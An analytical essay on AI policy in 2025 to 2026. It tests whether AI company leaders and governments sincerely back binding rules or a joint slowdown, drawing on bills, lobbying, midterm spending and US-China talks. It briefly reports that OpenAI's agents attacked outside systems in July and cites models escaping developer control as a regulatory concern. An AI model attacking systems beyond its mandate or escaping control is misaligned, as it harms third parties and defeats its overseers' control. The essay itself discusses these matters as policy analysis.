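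The European Union's AI Act covers every developer that sells there, including Chinese ones. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the code of practice that helps companies comply with it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it. In May 2023 Altman asked the American government to license the most powerful models. Later that month he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU law, but he withdrew the threat within days.

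### One national law, or none?

OpenAI told California in August 2024 that it preferred a federal law. Seven months later it asked the White House for a voluntary partnership between the federal government and companies, and for relief from state laws. If Washington had agreed, OpenAI and its rivals would have faced fewer binding rules.

A company can sincerely prefer one national law to fifty state ones, which could be expensive to follow and contradict each other. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* argues that most developers and nearly all uses of present-day AI shouldn't face a "50-state patchwork". But to pass the test, a company has to support a national law that would restrain it and its rivals at least as much as the state laws it wants to remove. The ten-year moratorium that Congress considered in 2025 would have blocked state laws without replacing them, and Amodei publicly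 opposed it.

Later proposals offer something in exchange for preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, which a safety group criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Six days later, Shaw's *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (2026) reported that a dozen congressional aides had flown to Texas at the industry's expense, where they met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies that were lobbying Congress to override state rules.

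On 9 September 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. That brings it closer to Altman's 2023 position and meets the test of supporting rules that would bind its rivals. But OpenAI changed its position after its own agents had attacked outside systems, when some regulation was becoming more likely regardless of what the company said.

### Anthropic's essays and Anthropic's bill

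Amodei's June essay compares frontier models to aeroplanes. He wants independent testers to check the models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

In October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, which relays a report by Politico, the bill differs from the June essay in several ways:

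- The government could block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.
- The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Automated research had dropped off the list.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could halt a model.
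- States would lose their own rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

No AI incident so far has done that much damage. The July attack by OpenAI's agents caused little economic harm, so the government might have struggled to show that the attack met the standard. A rule that applies only when catastrophe is imminent also does little to slow a race, because developers can go as fast as they like until then.

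Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Anthropic may have asked for judicial approval because it feared that officials would punish any company they disliked, or because it wanted to avoid another suspension. The override of state laws is harder to defend, since Anthropic had argued in June that states should keep all their power to regulate AI unless Congress passed a strong law.

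Amodei's November essay asks for much more, in five principles. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists them:

1. Companies must assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they sell it.
2. A government agency or authorised testers check models, with power to block those that are too dangerous.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's.
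4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successor.
5. Regulators can stop the training or release of a model that passes set levels of capability without matching safeguards.

The fourth and fifth would limit the speed of every American developer, including Anthropic. A company that feared only its American rivals should welcome both. Amodei now also says federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further, which conflicts with the October draft.

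Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, had called that draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. He was much harsher after the November essay. In a post reproduced in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he agrees with many of the essay's principles but notes that Anthropic has supported "exactly one federal bill", which contained none of them. He thinks the company's lobbying is consistent with wanting to race towards self-improving AI with as little democratic oversight as possible.

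His charge is too broad, given the state laws Anthropic says it helped pass. But he is right that a bill is better evidence than an essay, because lobbyists ask legislators to vote for a bill. He also proposes a fair way to settle the matter. Someone would draft the strong law Amodei describes, and Anthropic would say publicly whether it supports it.

Other critics think even that law would be too weak. Andrew Yoon, of the safety nonprofit CivAI, says AI progress could still accelerate dramatically under Amodei's plan. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress regulates it. The bill would bind every American developer, but Amodei can oppose it without contradicting himself because it wouldn't bind China.

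### Who paid whom in the midterms

Spending on the November 2026 elections also shows what kind of regulation some of these people want. Leading the Future, a fund that supports light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Its donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which supports stricter rules and received money from Anthropic and Amodei, spent more than $63 million.

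Leading the Future and Public First clashed most directly over Alex Bores, the architect of New York's RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him in the Democratic primary, which he lost.

Brockman's donations are his own, and opposing Bores isn't the same as opposing all rules, since Leading the Future says it wants a national framework. Still, Brockman, OpenAI's president, was funding a campaign against Bores, who wrote a binding law, in the same year that OpenAI called for one. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites a New York Times report that Brockman backed out of giving the fund another $25 million in September, the month of OpenAI's call. He may have changed his mind, or the fund may have become an embarrassment. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026)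 describes AI funds changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash.

Musk spent over $445 million, far more than either fund, but he spent it on Republican candidates generally, so we can infer little from it about what rules he wants for xAI.

### A pause that included everyone

Company leaders have commented several times on slowing down together. The table's 2023 entry comes from *Governance of superintelligence*, by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and its last entry comes from OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Scientific American reported Anthropic's June proposal, which accompanied the company's *When AI builds itself*.

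| Date | Speaker | Position on a joint slowdown | Would they stop if everyone did? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever | Leading developers could agree to limit how fast AI improves each year | They might slow down |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | Asked whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined, he said he thought so | Probably |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Proposed a global mechanism to slow or even pause development | Possibly, with proof that others had slowed |
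| November 2026 | Amodei | A pause is undesirable, but the law should limit speed | They would slow down |
| November 2026 | Altman and Brockman | Developers should share safety standards and limit how far superintelligence can surpass people | No promise |

Hassabis gave the clearest answer in an interview at Davos, where he said that a slowdown would be no use unless the whole world agreed at least to minimum standards. Someone who sincerely believed the replacement argument would say the same. But Google has opposed binding rules that were much closer to becoming law than a pause is, so his answer is weak evidence of what the company would do if a pause were proposed.

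Anthropic loosely modeled its proposal on arms-control agreements covering intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The leading labs would have to join, and there would have to be a credible way to show that they had slowed. This fits what Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said when it rewrote its safety framework in February. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

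In July, workers at leading AI companies called for a slowdown too. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reports that Altman and other AI leaders said they supported pacing, the term used in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Pacing doesn't mean halting, so their support doesn't show whether they would stop if everyone else did.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, wants leaders to say plainly whether they would want a pause that included everyone. Thezvi asks this of Amodei and presumes he would say no. Altman and Brockman come close to answering in their November statement, where they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

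Someone who cites the race can honestly say he doesn't support rules that would bind his rivals. He may think the cures and wealth AI could bring are worth the danger. But then he should defend those benefits and his own safety record instead of pointing to China. If he says he does support such rules, he has to explain what he is doing to make a joint pause possible.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

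On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day. The next exchange was due by November. Amodei applauds the channel, but it doesn't limit what either country may build. It could prevent a misunderstanding after an attack by runaway agents, much as the Cold War hotline was meant to prevent an accidental nuclear war.

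The Chinese government has offered to cooperate on AI in general terms, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. It hasn't promised to hold back its most capable models if America does the same. Chinese state media rejected Amodei's September proposal as a plan to contain China. It is easy to read the proposal that way because Amodei wants the two countries to coordinate on safety while America keeps its export controls. China would be agreeing to slow down while it was behind and short of chips.

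In his June essay, he goes further and proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips with each other and deny them to outsiders until joining becomes attractive. China could eventually join, but until then the coalition is a way to win the race. We should apply the test to Trump and Xi too. Each can cite a rival's progress, and neither has publicly offered to stop if the other does.

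### Sincere reasons to say no

The most serious objection to a treaty is that the other side might cheat. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* also argues that Anthropic understates how hard the technology would be to control. Inspectors can count missiles, and satellites can spot a large data centre, but neither can tell from outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers.

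How reliable inspections must be depends on the payoffs. Let q be the chance that the rival cheats without being caught. With the payoffs in the original prisoner's dilemma, keeping to a treaty is worth 3 × (1 − q) on average and an open race is worth 2, so the treaty is better only if q is below one third. With the final payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer, the treaty is worth 5 × (1 − q) and a race is worth 1, so the treaty is better as long as q is below 80%. Two sincere people who both think q is 50% can therefore disagree, one opposing the treaty and the other supporting it, because they assume different payoffs.

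But someone whose only objection is verification should want better verification and be willing to fund it. The objection also doesn't apply to American law, because American inspectors can enter American data centres. Altman said in November that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI really knows what the other is doing, and complained of a "race dynamic in the fog of war" (TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). A law that required inspections would reduce some of that uncertainty without a treaty.

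Another objection is that big companies like rules because small ones can't afford to follow them. This is often true, but Anthropic's June framework would exempt start-ups. It covers only developers of very large models whose AI business brings in over $500 million a year or whose AI research costs over $1 billion a year, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The waiting period might even hurt the leader most. If it applied only to models that advance the frontier, a company with a three-month lead could lose nearly all of it during a 90-day wait.

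### When support becomes expensive

Supporting a law is cheap when it is unlikely to pass. Suppose a waiting period would cost a company $10 billion in delayed sales, and that supporting it in public brings $1 billion of goodwill. If the company's support raises the chance of passage from 5% to 7%, the expected cost is $200 million, and even a company that hates the idea should support it. If its support would raise the chance from 40% to 60%, the expected cost is $2 billion, and only a company that wants the law for other reasons would speak up. (These figures are invented.)

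Congress had passed no federal AI law by the midterms, so supporting rules in 2026 mostly required little sacrifice. It may require more in 2027, because Democrats won the House, and its new members include Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the architect of Colorado's AI law, though Trump can still veto whatever they pass.

A company can make its support more convincing before then by drafting a bill, because readers can compare the text with the company's speeches and criticize it as Bullock did. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports Altman's remark in September that focusing on safety would have a cost. The remark commits OpenAI to much less than a draft bill would, because he didn't propose a rule that would impose the cost.

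Spending money also helps show support, if the amount is large for the company. Public First's $63 million would be small for Anthropic even if the company had paid all of it, because it equals about seven hours of Anthropic's sales at October's rate.

A company takes a greater risk when it accepts inspection before its rivals have to, because an inspector may find something embarrassing that uninspected rivals can use against it. Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI followed. In November OpenAI named METR and Apollo Research among those who would test its models' safety.

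Anthropic has also imposed a 14-day version of the waiting period on itself while asking Congress to require 60 to 90 days. This is consistent with the race argument, since a company may be able to wait two weeks on its own but three months only if its rivals wait too. If a bill with the longer wait comes to a vote, Anthropic can no longer cite its American rivals as a reason to oppose it.

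## Do the same tests catch self-serving calls to slow down?

People who want AI development to slow down can have selfish reasons too. A company that is behind can catch up while the leaders wait, and a leader can gain from rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. A government gains if only its rival slows down. We should therefore put the same questions to both sides, with small changes.

| To someone who wants to continue | To someone who wants to slow down |
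|---|---|
| When would you stop? | When would you let work resume? |
| Would you accept a rule that binds you as well as your rivals? | Would the rule you want bind you first, or at least at the same time? |
| Do you hurry less when your lead grows? | Do you ask for less when the danger turns out smaller, and for more when it turns out greater? |

### Musk's letter and Musk's company

Musk founded X.AI Corporation in Nevada on 9 March 2023, according to a business filing (eNCA, *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*). Later that month he signed an open letter asking all developers to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter appeared on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Musk helped fund (ABS-CBN, *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*).

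The filing became public only in April, so people who read the letter in March couldn't take Musk's new company into account. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether he had disclosed the company when he signed, according to *Elon Musk’s courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026).

The letter partly passes the first test. It gave a minimum length for the pause and said developers should use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit.

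It does badly on the second, at least in Musk's case. His company had no model, so it could have spent the six months hiring researchers and buying chips without breaking the pause. xAI released its first Grok model in November 2023, after the six months would have ended, and it was still weaker than GPT-4. If a company is 18 months behind its rivals and keeps working while they pause for six months, it ends up only 12 months behind.

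Musk might have gained less than this suggests. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI wasn't yet training GPT-5, so a short pause might not have delayed it much. The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million* also reports Musk's admission that xAI "partly" distils OpenAI's models, and a company that learns from the leader's models has less to learn from when the leader pauses.

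His later statements show little change in how dangerous he thinks AI is. In April 2023 he said it had the potential for "civilization destruction" (Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*). At the trial three years later he made a version of the replacement argument when he said, "If we build the robots, I can make sure that they're safe". The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told his lawyers that "despite these risks" he was building a company "in the exact same space" (AP's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney in trial over company’s evolution* (2026)). In September 2026 he endorsed Amodei's call for pacing with the words "Dario is right", but he didn't say what xAI would do about it. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its development.

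Musk's fear is probably real. He told OpenAI's other founders about it years before he had a company to protect, and he backed SB 1047, which would have bound his own company, xAI. But he gave up nothing by signing the letter, so his signature is very weak evidence of what he would sacrifice. It also isn't evidence about whether a pause was a good idea. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers, also signed the letter, and neither owned a company that was trying to catch up with OpenAI.

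### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier.

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post Sacks was answering, called the attack "perplexing".

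The mechanism Sacks has in mind is plausible. An audit costs about the same whatever the size of the company. If it costs $20 million, a developer with $100 million in annual sales would have to spend 20% of its sales on the audit, while Anthropic, at its October 2026 rate of sales, would spend about 0.025%.

A week later Anthropic replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), which makes three main points. First, California's SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Second, tens of thousands of start-ups are Anthropic's customers, so hurting them "makes no sense for us". Third, Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

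The exemption is the best of the three. It exempts the $100 million developer in the example, and a company that wanted to keep small rivals out probably wouldn't have suggested it. It doesn't remove the whole problem, because a challenger that has just passed $500 million would still pay 4% of its sales for the same audit. Lawfare also reports that start-ups dispute that such exemptions spare them.

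The point about customers is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic could want as many start-ups as possible to buy Claude and none to compete with it. Giving up Chinese sales shows that Anthropic will lose revenue for some of its beliefs, but those beliefs are about China, and Sacks's charge was about American competitors.

Sacks has financial interests too. tportal's *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv* reports that Vultron, an AI start-up that serves government contractors, received $22 million in July 2025 from Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded. He says he and the firm have sold most of their AI holdings. Either way, his interests don't show that he is wrong, just as Anthropic's don't show that Amodei is.

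### Pacing before the share sale

Sacks repeated the charge in September 2026, the day after Amodei called for pacing and about two months before Anthropic's shares began trading. This time he proposed a test. He told Amodei and Altman, "You guys are the frontier," so if their unreleased models frightened them, they should "go ahead" and slow down without asking for an antitrust exemption or new regulation. If they didn't slow down, he said, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or "an election-season psyop" (Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026)).

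In September, Anthropic didn't have a good answer to this question. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that the only step Anthropic promised to take alone was to let outsiders inspect it, while any real slowing depended on others. In the essay containing that promise, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A sincere person would describe escaping a prisoner's dilemma that way, but so would a company that wanted credit for restraint without giving anything up.

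By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed a training run and, for two weeks at a time, stopped using its newest models for capability research. These steps were small and outsiders can't fully check them, but by Sacks's standard they should count somewhat in Anthropic's favor.

Amodei's position has also changed with the evidence, since he asked for a slowdown only once he thought the danger had grown. We don't know if he would ask for less if the danger fell. The law he proposes relies on capability thresholds, but he gives no values for them (Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*), so nobody can say in advance when a company could go ahead.

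Townhall complained that the September essay didn't mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic more than audits would. In November Amodei wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, whereas a company that only wanted protection from lawsuits would have asked for the opposite. Thezvi quotes Amodei's passage and strongly agrees with it.

Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came close to a launch or a financing event. Clark's essay on AI building itself came three days after the company confidentially filed for a listing, the September essay came ten days before the launch of Claude Opus 5.5, and the November essay came eleven days after the shares began trading. The blogger admits he can't prove that anyone planned this.

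Such coincidences happen easily at busy companies. If a company has one launch or financing event a month, evenly spaced, about 76% of days fall within eleven days of one. Three warnings issued on random dates would all fall that close to an event 43% of the time.

Warning about your own product just before selling shares is also a risky way to raise the price. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reported that the banks managing the sale could have lowered the valuation or postponed it. The sale went very well, but nobody could have been sure of that in September.

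Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* offers another explanation, that Anthropic's warnings are good marketing because they are sincere. The warnings help it recruit researchers who share its worries. If so, knowing that Anthropic benefits from the warnings doesn't help us decide whether it means them.

Reed Albergotti, a technology editor at Semafor, also thinks Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". But *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator who agrees that Anthropic's staff are worried but still calls the company hypocritical. Shapira complains that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". The tests in the table can't settle that dispute, because it is about the effect of Anthropic's example, not anyone's motives.

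Some critics go further and suspect the whole safety movement, because Anthropic investors such as Jaan Tallinn fund many of its organisations. Tallinn's shares can't explain his worry about existential risk, because he co-founded a Cambridge research centre on the subject in 2012, nine years before Anthropic existed. The shared donors are still a good reason to want evaluators with other funders. Sacks called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and adding a second evaluator would be a better response to that than arguing about METR's honesty.

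### Is a slowdown a way to contain China?

*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, on 16 September 2026. The commentators it quotes think that Amodei, who wants to slow down, and the American officials who refuse to are both trying to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that a leader struggling to keep its place wants "everyone else to slow down". He predicted that no company would slow down itself.

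Ma is right about one part of Amodei's plan, the tighter chip controls, which would hold China back and do Anthropic very little harm. The other part is a waiting period for American developers, which would slow Anthropic too. It would also shorten America's lead unless Chinese developers slowed down as well, so it would be a strange way to contain a rival. Ma's prediction also fared badly, because within nine days OpenAI had announced its second pause, though the extent of that pause is unclear.

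The same tests should apply to China's own proposals. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government called for testing AI according to its risk and for keeping it under human control. It also objected to exclusive groups and technological barriers that stop other countries from developing AI. In September 2026 a Foreign Ministry spokesman again asked for open and inclusive development.

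China would gain a lot from the end of chip controls, as America gains from keeping them. The 2023 initiative would not have obliged China to hold back its most capable models, so it does no better on the second test than a request for chip controls, which also requires little of the government making it. Since 2023, Chinese law has required Chinese developers to submit public chatbots for security reviews, but those reviews mostly cover what the chatbots may say and don't limit how capable they become.

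### When sincere people fail

Antitrust law can make a sincere person look insincere. Suppose two chief executives would each be willing to delay their next model by three months if the other did. If one phones the other to arrange it, prosecutors could treat the call as an agreement between competitors to restrict supply. So neither phones, and outsiders conclude that neither wants a deal. This is why Amodei, in his September essay, asked the American government to "mediate or at least enable these discussions". But antitrust law is only a partial excuse, because it doesn't stop a company from slowing down alone, as Sacks said, or from publicly asking for an exemption.

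Security causes a similar problem. Suppose a company postpones a training run because it has found a flaw that would let thieves copy its models. It can't describe the flaw until it's fixed, so outsiders suspect a publicity stunt. An evaluator inside the company could confirm the reason without describing the flaw. According to Infobae, Anthropic has told its evaluators that it may remove sensitive information from their reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. If it keeps that promise, it will be harder to use security as an excuse for silence.

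Large companies also contradict themselves by accident. A marketing department might advertise "the model no rival can match" on the same day its chief executive tells a Senate committee that rivals are a month behind. The company would fail the test for claiming both to lead and to be replaceable, even though the chief executive was honest and had never seen the advertisement. It would be fairer to ask him which claim he stands by and see whether the company corrects the other.

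### When insincere people pass

The easiest way to make a self-serving call to slow down is to attach a condition that will never be met. In June 2026 Anthropic said it might slow down if its rivals verifiably did so too, and Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". That may be unfair to Anthropic, since a sincere believer in the race argument would set the same condition. But we can't tell from the statement alone whether the company is sincere.

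People who want to slow down can also set conditions that nobody can meet. A hypothetical campaigner might say that work can resume once developers prove that AI will never harm anyone. Nobody could prove that even about a simple tool, so he is asking for a permanent ban and calling it a pause. Wanting a ban isn't dishonest, but he should say that he wants one.

Suppose 100 sincere speakers and 100 self-serving ones take a test like this, and 70 of the sincere and 40 of the self-serving pass. If we trusted the results, we would misjudge 70 of the 200 speakers, because 30 sincere ones would fail and 40 self-serving ones would pass.

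| | Sincere | Self-serving | Share who are sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 70 | 40 | 64% |
| Fail | 30 | 60 | 33% |

A third of the people who fail one test are sincere, so one failure isn't enough to call anyone a fraud. If the two tests were independent, only 20% of the people who failed both would be sincere. But the tests aren't independent, because antitrust law or a careless marketing department can make the same honest person fail both.

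Tests also become less reliable once people know about them. If self-serving speakers learn what to say and 65 of them pass instead of 40, only 52% of those who pass are sincere.

That matters most for tests that people can pass by talking. Anyone can quickly name a condition for stopping or resuming. It is harder to fake a position that changes with the evidence, because speeches are dated and can be compared with the evidence at the time. The evidence will eventually favour something the speaker doesn't want, though that may take years.

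The hardest test to fake is whether whoever calls for a slowdown accepts the restriction first, provided that it hurts them and outsiders can check it. Musk could have passed in 2023 by announcing his company and keeping it idle for the six months he asked of others. Even then, we'd have to check that the sacrifice was real. OpenAI's decision not to list its shares in 2026 would fail that check because, according to Hindustan Times, the company had already indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready until 2027.
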